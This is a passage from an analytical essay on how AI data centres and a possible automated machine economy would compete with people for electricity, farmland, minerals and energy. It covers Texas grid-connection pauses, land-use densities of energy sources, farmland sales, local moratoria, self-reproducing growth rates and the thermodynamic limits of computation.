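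The household tariff understates what people would pay for electricity if they had to. Few people would give up their refrigerator to save $1.40, and someone who needs air conditioning to survive an afternoon would pay all they had. But at $1.40 per kilowatt-hour, a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would owe $1,260, up from about $160. A rich family could pay that, but a poor one would have to turn off nearly everything. In a pure auction, some accelerators would keep running while some people went without cooling, even though the cooling mattered far more.

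### Queues and the Texas pause

A shared grid divides electricity only partly by price. Households usually pay a tariff that changes slowly, and a company that wants a large new connection has to apply and wait, however much it is willing to pay. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including power stations, batteries and large users, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

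Texas is a good test of how far price decides who gets electricity, because it relies on markets more than most American states. It has no capacity auction like PJM's and instead counts on high prices during shortages to reward power stations. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had received connection requests for more than 1,800 projects. About 90% were data centres. Together the projects could draw more than 474 GW, about five times the grid's record demand.

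On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit the data centres in the queue. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large users, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. Developers had to disclose whether they would generate their own power, how much water they would use, who owned them and any subsidies they received, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to slow the industry.

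Abbott added another pause on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency had resumed by 16 November, but the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that the whole freeze had not ended, though many people thought it had. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. Its audit reports were due on 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them a week later.

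In September, ERCOT sorted the queue, conditionally putting 204 projects (66 GW) in its top tier and 158 projects (128 GW) in a second tier for further study. It excluded another 373 projects (302 GW) from Batch Zero. The utility commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Developers often apply in several places for one data centre, so much of the load in the queue was probably never going to be built. However, the top tier alone equals almost three-quarters of the state's record demand.

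### Special terms for large users

Texas also wants data centres to pay for the equipment they need. Under a draft contract that the commission's staff published in November, a large user would pay the full cost of its own connection and make non-refundable contributions towards the transmission equipment that links it to the grid. It would also owe a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract. Suppose a company reserves 500 MW, the minimum is 80%, and it uses only 200 MW. It would still pay charges for 400 MW, so households would cover less of the cost of its unused connection. A minimum bill also discourages companies from reserving power they may never need.

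The contract doesn't fully protect households, because a data centre that pays the full cost of its own line can still raise the wholesale price that everyone pays. Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to require new data centres to secure power from new plants through 15-year contracts. If a data centre has no such contract, its supplier would buy capacity for it in a separate auction.

Regulators can also require data centres to switch off first during a shortage. The law behind the Texas contract, Senate Bill 6, requires large new users to be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. PJM considered connecting some large users without buying capacity for them and cutting their supply when power ran short, but dropped the proposal after wide opposition. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is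 under strain. It estimates that such flexible connections, together with other measures, could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the projects waiting in grid connection queues worldwide.

A developer has good reason to accept such an offer. Switching off the $2-an-hour accelerator for 50 hours a year would lose at most $100 in rent, while waiting another year for a connection that never requires switching off would lose about $14,000. Some customers can't tolerate interruptions, and restarting a large training run takes time, but the difference is large enough to make up for a lot of inconvenience. The batteries and backup generators on site could also keep at least some of the computers on.

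### Data centres with their own power stations

A developer can avoid the queue by building a gas-fired plant on site. In August 2026, developers were planning about 180 GW of gas plants for data centres in the United States, compared with 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW everywhere else, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026). Much of this capacity may never operate. Earlier in the year, the IEA found that builders had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects, and it expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

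On-site power is expensive because a data centre with no grid to fall back on needs spare generating capacity. The IEA estimates that such a site needs 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. A 500 MW data centre would need 650 to 850 MW.

Households don't pay for these plants through their grid charges, but they still compete with them for equipment and fuel. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a utility that wants a turbine for its own customers now waits longer and pays more. A data centre that buys power directly from an existing plant can be worse for households than one that builds a new plant. If a nuclear station that used to serve the grid sells its output to the data centre next door, the grid has to replace that power for its other customers, and in a tight market even a small loss of supply can raise the capacity price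 sharply.

### Price or politics

Data centres' ability to pay has raised some households' bills on today's grids but hasn't pushed households off them. Governors, regulators and grid operators decide who connects, who pays for new lines and whose supply stops first. In Texas, a governor's letter was enough to stop companies that would have paid more. Households have votes, and data centres still use a small enough share of the electricity that officials can restrict them without shutting down much of the economy.

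Political decisions can hold down electricity prices without adding supply. PJM's auction for 2028/29 reached its price cap and still left the region 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliable supply, a gap equal to about 5% of the capacity it bought. The cap kept bills lower, but households will share the risk of blackouts unless data centres have to switch off first. Removing the cap might not close the gap quickly. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) concluded that prices set one year at a time are not enough to attract investment in new plants. PJM planned to ask the federal energy regulator for permission to buy extra supplies separately, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs*.

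Price matters much more for goods that countries trade, such as turbines and fuel. In 2022, European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for liquefied natural gas, and both countries had blackouts. In 2026, war in the Middle East again disrupted gas shipments, and prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since that crisis. If data centres burn much more gas, a poor country that imports its fuel could lose electricity even if it has no data centres. Its regulators can decide how to share the power it has, but they can't stop richer buyers abroad from outbidding it for fuel.

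## Land for food, land for power

Data-centre buildings take up little land, but supplying their power can take a great deal. Breakthrough Journal's *Why Land Use Is the Dumbest Argument in the Data Center Fight* compares land area with power capacity at 428 American sites, about 80% of them still proposed, permitted or under construction. The median site has 0.56 acres, or about 2,300 square metres, per megawatt. At that rate, the world's 120 GW of data centres would occupy about 270 square kilometres, less than half the area of Chicago. Running them on solar power would take about 5,500 square kilometres of panels, twenty times that area.

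### Power per square metre

Areal power density is the average power produced or used per square metre of land. The median data centre has about 440 W of capacity per square metre. A solar farm yields about 10 W per square metre, averaged over day and night and all seasons, so it has to be much larger than the data centre it supplies.

In *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022) traced the outlines of 736 American solar farms on satellite images and divided each farm's yearly output by its area. The median was 12.6 W per square metre for panels at a fixed angle and 11.1 W for panels that turn to follow the sun. These areas leave out unused land around the panels. At one large Nevada plant, the panels occupy 69% of the site, and a typical sun-tracking farm with that layout would average 7.6 W per square metre over the whole site. But panels have improved since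 2019, when the data end, so 10 W is a fair round number for a new farm.

*Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* (Lovering, Swain and colleagues, 2022) compares the land use of all the main sources of electricity, including the mines and wells that supply their fuel. The table converts the paper's medians into watts per square metre and uses them to calculate the land needed to generate the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025.

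| Source of electricity | Watts per square metre | Land to supply all data centres in 2025 (square km) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, including uranium mines | 1,600 | 34 |
| Wind, turbine bases and roads only | 88 | 630 |
| Natural gas, including well pads and pipelines | 28 | 2,000 |
| Coal, including mines | 11 | 4,900 |
| Solar panels on the ground | 5.7 | 9,700 |
| Wind, whole wind farm | 1 | 58,000 |
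| Wood grown as fuel | 0.2 | 280,000 |

Their solar figure is below 10 W partly because it includes many older plants. The two wind figures differ so much because turbine bases and access roads take up only about 1% of a wind farm. Farmers can use most of the rest.

The nuclear figure depends on what researchers count. Adding the exclusion zones around Chernobyl and Fukushima would reduce it to about 1,000 W per square metre. *Energy Sprawl or Energy Efficiency* (McDonald, Fargione and colleagues, 2009) estimated that nuclear power needs 1.9 to 2.8 square kilometres per terawatt-hour a year, or 41 to 60 W per square metre, which is still several times more than solar provides. A computing industry that ran on nuclear power would therefore need very little land, and it would compete seriously with farming only if its power came mainly from sunlight or plants.

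These figures exclude power lines, which can affect farms far from any data centre. A New Jersey power company asked Maryland's regulator to approve a 70-mile high-voltage line to supply Northern Virginia. The preferred route crosses a 150-year-old family orchard, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Virginia data centers are running out of power*.

### One hectare, two uses

Suppose one hectare (10,000 square metres) of farmland yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year, which is close to the world average. Wheat contains about 3,300 kilocalories per kilogram, so the crop supplies food energy at an average rate of 1.5 kW. A person needs about 100 W, so this is enough for about 15 people, before subtracting seed and waste. Solar panels on the same hectare would generate an average of 100 kW of electricity, about 65 times as much.

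To compare what a wheat farmer and a solar developer could each pay for the land, assume that wheat sells for $220 a tonne and solar electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour. Growing the wheat costs two-thirds of the revenue, and building and maintaining the panels costs $36 a megawatt-hour.

| One hectare for a year | Wheat | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 1.5 kW of food energy | 100 kW of electricity |
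| Enough for | 15 people's food | 80 American homes, or 70 accelerators |
| Revenue | $770 | $35,000 |
| Left to pay rent | about $250 | about $3,500 |

On these assumptions, the solar company could pay 14 times the farmer's rent. But the result depends heavily on the price of electricity. The hectare produces 876 megawatt-hours a year, so each extra dollar per megawatt-hour adds $876 to what the company could pay, more than the whole wheat crop brings in. If the price fell by $4, the company would have nothing left for rent and the farmer would keep the land.

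A company that used the electricity for its own accelerators could pay much more rent for the land. In the earlier example of a $40,000 accelerator renting for $2 an hour, the owner could afford about 35 cents per kilowatt-hour. If power from panels and enough batteries to run day and night cost 12 cents, the remaining 23 cents would come to about $200,000 a year per hectare. Competition between landowners would normally keep the actual rent far lower, because a company won't pay $200,000 for one field if the next one is available for $4,000.

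### When panels would need farmland

Solar panels producing 10 W per square metre would need about 2 million square kilometres of land to supply people's total energy use of 20 TW. That is about an eighth of the world's roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland, or 4% of cropland and pasture together. The actual area would be smaller, because the 20 TW includes fuel energy that power stations and engines now waste.

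Solar panels don't have to go on farmland. Lovering and colleagues cite an estimate that American roofs could in principle produce 1,400 terawatt-hours a year. That is almost three times what the world's data centres used in 2025. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, and panels on half of it would generate about 45 TW on average. Other hot deserts together cover roughly the same area. Floating panels on 5% of the oceans would add 180 TW if engineers could make them survive storms at a reasonable cost.

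Solar panels could supply about 100 TW, some 1,800 times what data centres use now, before they physically had to move onto farmland. Including the oceans would raise the limit to about 300 TW. These figures leave out the heat that dark panels would absorb, and much desert is too steep or remote to use.

Lower costs could draw solar developers to farmland much sooner, because it is usually flat and close to roads and power lines. If electricity from a remote desert costs $10 a megawatt-hour more to deliver, a developer saves $8,760 a year per hectare by building on a field near customers, or 35 times the rent in the wheat example. Farms near cities and substations could therefore lose land to panels even when there is plenty of empty desert, unless zoning rules prevent it.

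### Shared fields and food from electricity

Some land can produce food and power together. About half of American wind capacity shares land with crops or pasture, according to a 2009 estimate that Lovering and colleagues cite. Sheep can graze on solar farms, trimming the grass and giving the farmer a second income (WVTF, *As farmers face mounting financial pressures, advocates want to keep farmland away*, 2026). But grazing between panels produces less food than a good wheat field would.

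Replacing energy crops with solar panels would reduce food production much less than replacing food crops. McDonald and colleagues estimate that producing a terawatt-hour of maize ethanol each year takes 320 to 375 square kilometres, which works out to about 0.3 W per square metre. Solar panels yield about 30 times as much. The United States makes roughly 330 terawatt-hours of ethanol a year, which implies more than 100,000 square kilometres of maize. Panels on that land would generate over 1 TW on average, about 20 times what the world's data centres use. Farmers would lose the animal feed that ethanol plants make from the leftover grain, and cars would need to run on electricity.

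People may eventually be able to make food without fields. A few companies already split water with electricity and feed the hydrogen to edible bacteria, though they make very little food this way. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, which is plausible but unproven at large scale, one hectare of solar panels would feed about 200 people instead of 15. Feeding eight billion people would take 4 TW of electricity from 400,000 square kilometres of panels, an area less than 1% of today's farmland.

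This would free a huge amount of land, but people would then compete with computers for electricity. Each person's food would take about 500 W, or 12 kilowatt-hours a day. That would cost $1.20 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and $4.20 at the 35 cents the accelerator's owner could afford.

### What developers are buying

For now, data centres themselves are too small to threaten the American food supply. Breakthrough Journal estimates that they occupy about 27,000 acres (110 square kilometres) of the United States and would occupy at most 215,000 acres in 2035, an area equal to 0.02% of the country's farmland. Development of all kinds, mainly low-density housing, took 11 million acres of American farmland and ranchland between 2001 and 2016.

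The journal's estimate does not include the land needed to generate power. If American data centres reached the forecast 194 GW of capacity in 2035, used the same share of that capacity as data centres worldwide do now, and ran entirely on solar power, they would need about 2.2 million acres of panels. That is ten times the journal's upper estimate, but only about a quarter of 1% of American farmland.

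Nearly one in five data centres operating in late 2026 stand on land that farmers were using in 2008 (Graddy-Lovelace, Haque and Bradshaw, 2026, *How AI data centers feed on farmland and the nation’s agricultural crisis*). The Washington Post found that about a third of the largest sites replaced farmland, and roughly 40% of hyperscale centres reused developed land (CBS News, *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*).

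A larger share of new data centres will be in the countryside, but the size of the shift depends on the definition of rural. The Pew Research Center found that 67% of planned data centres are in rural areas, which it defined to include thinly populated land on the edges of cities. The Daily Yonder's *Mapping rural data center development finds growing opposition* (2026) counted only counties outside metropolitan areas as rural, and found that they have about 6% of operating data centres and 12% of those approved or under construction.

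Developers can pay far more than farmers for a good site. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a family sold 173 acres with a fair market value of $590,000 for $10.2 million, according to Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026). At the median of 0.56 acres per megawatt, land at that price costs about $33,000 per megawatt of capacity. The accelerators, with their share of servers and buildings, would cost almost $29 million per megawatt at the earlier price, so paying 17 times the market value for land hardly affects the developer's budget.

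In Loudoun County, Virginia, one buyer reportedly offered $4.4 million an acre for farmland, about 35 times the county's median land price. That figure comes from *開發商出手就是10倍市價！資料中心掀搶地潮 「換作是誰都很難說不」*, an article in the Taiwanese business magazine 商業周刊. The article also reports that American land deals for data centres reached about $6 billion in the first half of 2026, up 79% in a year.

Farm Action's *Data Center Boom Leaves Rural America Shouldering the Costs* argues that such offers raise the price of farmland beyond what farmers, especially new ones, can pay. This seems likely near power lines and existing data centres. The industry needs too little land to have the same effect across a whole country, unless it also starts bidding for land for solar farms.

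Similar conversion is happening outside the United States. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) reports that developers are building on farmland near Mumbai and Bengaluru and looking for sites in Kenya's shrinking areas of suitable farmland.

### Owners, tenants and neighbours

Many landowners want to sell. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 of them sold about 1,700 acres to the developer QTS for $586 million, with individual payments ranging from around $1 million to more than $35 million (*Ninety-six landowners in Salem Township, Pennsylvania sold about 1,700 acres*, 2026). WVTF reports that high costs, tariffs and cuts to federal farm programmes have made farming less profitable, and that many farmers are near retirement.

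In August 2026, Blake Hurst, a Missouri farmer who used to lead the state's Farm Bureau, invited data centre developers to bid for his land. A neighbouring county had just paused a $6.3 billion data centre. Hurst pointed out that the county's population had fallen by about 13% since 2010 and that the project promised 130 jobs and more than $1 billion in tax revenue over 35 years. He argued that the developer would build elsewhere if the county blocked the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land*.

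Other owners refuse very large sums. A mother and daughter in Mason County, Kentucky, turned down $26 million for part of their family's 1,200 acres. The daughter had briefly signed a contract, partly because she feared the government would force a sale, according to Hindustan Times' *In 2025, an AI data center plan put a Kentucky family’s farmland*. By March 2026, the issue had reached Republican primaries, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* (2026).

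Tenant farmers can't choose whether the land they rent is sold. *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* (Lozano Carver, 2026) describes Cheyenne Buerger, who farmed 6,000 acres of family land in Texas and rented a few hundred more near Haskell. His landlord sold 600 acres for a Google data centre, and Buerger had 60 days to finish his crop and leave.

The Texas Farmers' Union has called for an immediate halt to new data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers*. Texas lost 2,000 farms in 2025, but farms were already closing for other reasons, so that number doesn't show how many closed because of data centres.

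*Farming for data* (Eriksen, 2026) notes that the dispute across the High Plains also involves power, water rights and who pays for infrastructure. In Texas, landowners generally own the groundwater beneath their land, so a developer that buys an irrigated farm may acquire its water too. Farming may not return even if a data centre later closes. *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* (Higgins and Nelson) says that the loss of farmland is generally permanent.

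### Local pauses and bans

Local governments can block construction even after land is sold, because zoning rules determine what an owner may build. Many have passed moratoria, temporary bans on new applications or approvals. In April 2026, Champaign County, Illinois, passed a one-year moratorium, and Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, passed an 18-month one. Hill County, Texas, and Huron County, Michigan, followed in May, with Huron's lasting three years, according to KBIA's *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate*. Champaign County is using the time to write zoning standards.

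By 7 October, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Counts vary with what each tracker includes. Tom's Hardware had already reported more than 500 restrictions in August.

At least 50 Indiana counties, more than half the state's total, had restricted data centers in some way by late October. Thirty-two had moratoria, and at least one, Marshall County, had made its ban permanent, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). Voters favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures they had decided by 4 November, according to Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

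So far, the restrictions have had little effect on total construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked them project by project and found that they were likely to delay only three, totalling about 2.3 GW. It expects 38 GW of American data-centre capacity in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most moratoria don't cancel existing approvals, and some end before a developer would need a permit. Others don't cover the site. Brownsville, Texas, has a moratorium, but it doesn't apply to a planned SpaceX data centre because the city removed that land from its limits.

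The 2.3 GW excludes the pause on Texas environmental permits and any projects that developers never propose because they expect opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition, counted 45 disrupted projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A disrupted project may still open on time or move to another county, however. Local bans therefore protect particular places better than they protect farmland in general. They would limit the industry's total land use only if states or most suitable places adopted them.

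### How much plant growth people already take

People have already displaced other species on a huge scale by using land. Farming covers 30 to 38% of the world's ice-free land, compared with 0.4% for the energy system, according to Lovering and colleagues. Ecologists measure the effect as human appropriation of net primary production, the share of potential plant growth that people take or prevent:

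$$\text{share appropriated} = \frac{P_{\text{potential}} - P_{\text{left}}}{P_{\text{potential}}}$$

Here, *P*<sub>potential</sub> is how much plant matter would grow without people, and *P*<sub>left</sub> is how much remains for other species after the harvest. Suppose a hectare of forest would grow 10 tonnes of plant matter a year. A farmer clears it, grows 8 tonnes of wheat plants and removes 5 tonnes as grain and straw. That leaves 3 tonnes, so people have appropriated 70% of the potential growth. Paving the land for a data centre would raise this to 100%, while a solar farm with grass between its panels would leave some growth for insects and birds.

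Global estimates of people's share of plant growth depend on what researchers count. Farming and forestry take about 11% by Halloy's figures. Estimates that add the growth lost to land conversion are commonly about a quarter. The older figure of 40% also includes unharvested plants on land that people manage.

Farmers displaced wildlife because they wanted food and wild animals had no legal claim to the land. People could lose land to machines in the same way if nobody protected their claims to it. But farmers had to take fertile land, because crops need soil and water. Solar panels need only sunlight and space, so machines could expand across large areas of desert before they needed farmland.

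## How fast a machine economy's demand for energy and materials could grow

About 100 TW of solar power is available without using farmland, which is five times what people now use from all sources. How soon a machine-dominated economy would need all of it depends on how fast that economy grew. At present, the number of workers limits growth, because a company that builds a second factory has to find people to run it. AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI able to replace people in nearly all tasks, including physical ones through robots) would remove that limit, because factories could make the robots that run the next factories. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines can build more machines.

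### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this speed. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which a stock of capital, such as factories, machines and power stations, can reproduce itself when all output is reinvested. Suppose $1 million of machines make $700,000 of new machines a year, after paying for materials and energy, while $100,000 of the old ones wear out. The stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles in

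$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{g} = \frac{0.69}{0.6} \approx 1.2\ \text{years}$$

Real industries depend on each other. Consider a simple economy with two industries, machinery and energy, in which nothing wears out. Making a dollar's worth of machinery a year takes $1 of installed machines and 20 cents of energy, and producing a dollar's worth of energy a year takes $4 of installed machines. The economy therefore needs $1 + 0.2 × $4 = $1.80 of machines for every dollar of machinery it makes in a year, so it grows at 1 ÷ 1.8 = 0.56 a year. If power stations cost twice as much, the growth rate falls to 1 ÷ 2.6 = 0.38 a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 1.2 to 1.8 years. Doubling the cost of the machines in an industry that holds only 1% of the economy's machines by value would slow growth by about 1%.

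With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists each industry's output, *A* the materials and energy each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The Von Neumann rate is the largest *g* that satisfies the equation with no negative outputs.

### A doubling in about a year

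Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, solved this equation for the United States, using government tables of what 398 industries bought from each other in 2017. His model replaces every worker with robots and computers and keeps the rest of today's technology. In the May 2026 revision, a $30,000 robot body works around the clock and does the work of about four employees, while a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130.

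The server draws about 12 kW, or 92 W for each worker it replaces, which is close to what a human body uses. For physical work, the robot's 1 kW adds 250 W per worker. But the computing power needed to match a brain is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, so the 92 W could be anywhere from about 1 W to 9 kW.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. In every row, plants run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

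| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace labour at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The last row implies that a little under half of the output that could go into growth goes to people instead. The results aren't very sensitive to the price of robots and computers. If both cost ten times as much, the rate in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means doubling every year and a half. A coarser calculation for 16 rich countries gave an average rate of 0.54 with free labour and today's working hours, the same as that method gives for the United States.

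Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar speed with much simpler arithmetic. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their equipment and buildings, which suggests a doubling in two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one. They also expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold, by doubling workers' productivity, tripling output through better management and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. The tripling seems optimistic, since much of the gap between good and bad factories comes from their equipment.

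Most of the growth in Binder's economy is in heavy industry. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to 20% and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output. If this is roughly right, people would compete for land and energy mainly with a machine economy's factories, mines and power stations, and much less with its computers.

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at full speed immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a shift from consumer goods to machinery without letting living standards fall. In the model, machinery output doubles within months because it starts so small. Energy supply grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each dollar it earns. If new plants take half a year to start operating and the economy reinvests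 half its output, energy supply doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With year-long delays and 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

Even a small initial investment could lead to rapid growth. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of American GDP into a fully automated sector each year. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling still takes just twelve years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

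### Metals, oil and electricity

A larger economy has to mine poorer ores. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today, so miners now dig up and grind 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that the copper content would fall to about 0.37% in an economy twice as large and 0.15% in one ten times as large. Mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper in the first case and 3.3 times as much in the second.

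This barely affects the growth rate, for the same reason that the 1% industry hardly mattered in the two-industry example. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need twice the equipment, growth falls from 0.788 to 0.786 a year. If extracting every metal ore takes two or three times the resources, growth falls by about 0.02. Iron, which a growing economy needs most, is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

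The estimate is less reliable for very large economies. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Mining speed could also be a problem. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling that stock would take 35 years at today's mining rate, so doubling it in two years would mean mining 17 times as fast. A machine economy could start with a smaller stock, since much of the copper is in houses and consumer goods it would not need to copy.

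Oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building the world's existing capital took roughly 500 billion. Expanding the capital stock fourfold means adding three times what exists now, which would use all the remaining oil. Binder gives this fourfold limit in his main text, but in his appendix he also counts the oil that vehicles and chemical plants would burn during the expansion, and concludes that oil could support little more than a doubling. Natural gas could support an eight- to tenfold expansion and coal a larger one, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

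Switching everything to electricity avoids the shortage of oil but slows growth. At the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, so a doubling takes about a year and a half instead of under a year. Four hours of storage wouldn't keep factories running through the night, and a grid with enough batteries to do so would expand even more slowly. With consumption and delays included, two years or more seems a better estimate of an electric machine economy's doubling time than one year.

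The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why power limits growth far more tightly than any other industry. A solar panel's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate the energy used to make it, and the growth rate of an economy that runs on panels can't exceed one divided by that time. For a grid built from today's solar equipment, Binder puts the payback time at about 1.6 years, which caps growth at 0.64 a year.

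Binder then designs a solar panel that would generate the energy used to make it as quickly as possible. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and replace after a year. With storage and 1,000 km power lines, such a system could double in about 16 days. The design relies on solar cells that nobody makes at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The 16-day figure is also a limit for energy supply alone, and Binder accepts that robots and chips might take longer to reproduce.

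The film would yield about 40 W per square metre, so 500,000 square kilometres of it could supply the 20 TW that people use today. Replacing it every year would leave about 50 million tonnes of waste film annually, roughly a tenth of current world plastic production. Iodine and caesium reserves would run out at around 100 TW and tin at around 1,000 TW, unless engineers found substitutes.

### The land and pollution that mining takes

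These growth rates leave out most of the harm from mining, because the tables include only what companies pay for, and a company often doesn't pay for a river it pollutes. Mining another 800 million tonnes of copper would mean grinding almost 200 billion tonnes of ore into wet powder, known as tailings. The tailings would cover about 2,500 square kilometres if heaped 50 metres deep. The pits and the rock that miners move to reach the ore would take up additional land.

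The world's mines cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Ten times as much mining, using land at the same rate, would take about 1 million square kilometres, equal to 2% of the world's cropland and pasture, and mining poorer ores would take more. Mines would therefore displace far less food production than solar panels could, but they can ruin land and water well beyond their boundaries. Many copper, nickel and zinc ores contain sulphur, which turns to acid when the crushed rock meets air and water. The acid dissolves toxic metals and can carry them into rivers and wells for decades after a mine closes. Tailings dams, which hold mine waste, also sometimes fail. In 2019, one at an iron mine near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed about 270 people.

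Substitute materials have their own problems. Refining aluminium ore leaves caustic red mud, and smelting a tonne of the metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, more than an average American home uses in a year. Dysprosium, which strengthens the magnets in many motors, is so scarce in its ores that producers have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths to get it. A fast-growing machine economy would probably dump the surplus.

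### The least energy a computation can use

More efficient chips could greatly reduce the energy that computers need. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, now called the Landauer limit.

A box with a single gas molecule in it shows where the limit comes from. If the molecule is in the left half, the box stores a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. One way is to push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. At temperature *T*, the molecule exerts an average pressure of *kT/V*, where *V* is the volume and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the work is

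$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT \ln 2$$

The molecule's own energy depends only on temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. The second law of thermodynamics rules out any cheaper method. At 300 kelvin (27 °C),

$$W = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.69 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}$$

and one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help on Earth. The chip would release less heat per bit, but even a perfect refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

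Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, turns this into a limit for AI chips. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards at least 8 bits, or about 10 counting the intermediate steps. The limit is therefore around 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for today's chips.

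A human brain may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that Binder also uses. The table shows how much power different hardware would need to match that rate.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power to match one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10¹³ | 100 W |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 W |
| Chips 200 times better, the most expected from current technology | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5 W |
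| Chips at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00003 W |

On these figures, matching the brains of eight billion people would take 0.8 TW with today's chips, as much as all human bodies use. At the Landauer limit, it would take less than 300 kW, which is less than a hundred electric kettles use.

Reversible computing could in principle use even less energy. An ordinary logic gate loses information, because its output usually isn't enough to work out its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the step backwards. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then undoes all its steps to clear its memory without erasing anything. Only the copy eventually has to be erased. A calculation with a trillion steps and a 1,000-bit answer might erase 1,000 bits instead of 10 trillion.

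Electrical resistance would still turn some energy into heat in a reversible computer. Running the circuits more slowly reduces this loss, but at a tenth of the speed, a computer needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing would therefore save energy partly by using more metal and floor space.

Herrmann-Pillath's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* argues that real computers can't reach the Landauer limit even in theory, and that tightening thermodynamic constraints therefore rule out explosive growth. The first claim is plausible, since the limit assumes that bits are erased very slowly. The second doesn't follow from it, because chips a thousand times less efficient than the limit allows would still be 3,000 times as efficient as today's.

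### Whether efficiency saves energy

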